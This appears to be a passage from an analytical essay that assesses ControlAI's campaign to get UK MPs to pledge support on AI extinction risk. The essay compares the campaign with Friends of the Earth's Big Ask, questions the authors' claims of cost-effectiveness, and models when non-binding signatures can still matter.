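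The Big Ask is the most encouraging example for ControlAI. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched the campaign in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a parliamentary motion. Such motions record an opinion and rarely lead to a debate, so signing one committed an MP to little. The government nevertheless announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and in November 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, the world's first binding national climate law.

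Friends of the Earth had much more than signatures, including a coalition of over 100 organisations. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, also backed the idea in 2006, so Labour ministers risked losing credit for it to the Conservatives. Neither main party's leadership gave ControlAI's supporters such help. lgonza and the co-author compared the two campaigns, noting that the Big Ask had its bill in the Queen's Speech at 18 months and ControlAI had 125 names at 16. But the names are a means of getting a government bill. The King's Speech of May 2026, about seventeen months into ControlAI's campaign, contained no AI bill.

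The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election, more because the Conservatives lost most of their seats than because MPs changed their minds. The network's 130 were about 37% of Conservative MPs, and 49 would be about 40% of the 121 elected in 2024. lgonza and the co-author take the fall as a sign of how fragile a single-party campaign is, but support within the party barely changed.

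ControlAI's cross-party list has some protection against election losses, but more than half of the MPs on it are Labour, so a heavy Labour defeat could remove many of them. Even a law can lose political support, as when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act.

lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that sign-ups are not policy impact and that support also has to survive elections. They nevertheless recommend ControlAI to donors as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. Nothing suggests that their ties to ControlAI, which they disclosed, led them to make up any figures, but their choices about whom to count and how to rate each request tend to favour the group. Recruitment speed mostly measures how good a campaign is at recruiting. To show influence, they would need evidence that supporters or ministers acted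 differently because of it.

### How signatures can matter without binding anyone

A campaign does not need every signer to be committed, because one MP is enough to introduce a bill in the Commons. ControlAI found that MP in Sobel, who was already on its list.

A campaign needs only one signatory to sponsor its bill, even if the others forget their pledges, and a longer list makes finding a sponsor more likely. If each signatory independently had a 1% chance of being willing to sponsor a bill, the chance of finding at least one sponsor would be about 22% with 25 signatories and about 72% with 125.

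Most bills like Sobel's fail, but MLex notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. Friends of the Earth used the same method for a climate bill, which it drafted and backbenchers from three parties presented before the government wrote its own. Ministers rarely adopt a backbencher's text, but they can use the idea once someone has shown that it can be written as a law.

Signatures also make it more respectable to talk about extinction. An MP who worries about it may fear sounding like a crank. It helps to be able to point to a former head of the civil service, a former defence secretary and two bishops who signed a statement about the same danger, even if they never mention AI again.

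The amendment, the bill and the September letter all came after ControlAI had built its list, and none of them depended on the pledge lasting. Sobel might have acted without the list, but a campaign group with no supporters in Parliament would have struggled to find him.

### Why they may be cheap

One reason to doubt that the pledges lasted is that people who do not care much can sign too. In a hypothetical legislature of 1,000 members, 100 care deeply about superintelligence. If signing carries no risk, all 100 sign, along with 10% of the other 900, so just over half of the 190 signatories are committed. If signing carries a real risk, perhaps only 1% of the others join the 100, which shortens the list to 109 names but raises the committed share to about 92%.

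ControlAI's British statement required almost nothing of most people who signed it. They reported what experts had said, praised AI in medicine and asked ministers to keep a promise. The AI company heads who signed the 2023 warning about extinction went on building more powerful systems, and Elon Musk was founding an AI company when he signed that year's call for a pause. If those signatures did not restrain people who were developing the technology, a similar one is unlikely to restrain a backbencher.

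Signing can also replace further action. An MP who receives many messages about AI can reply that they have joined the campaign, which satisfies the constituent without any more work.

On the 2024 election results, about 90 Labour MPs would have to side with every opposition MP to defeat the government in the Commons. ControlAI's list has 25 Labour MPs and almost no Conservative or Liberal Democrat MPs. Even if every signatory were willing to rebel, the government would win easily.
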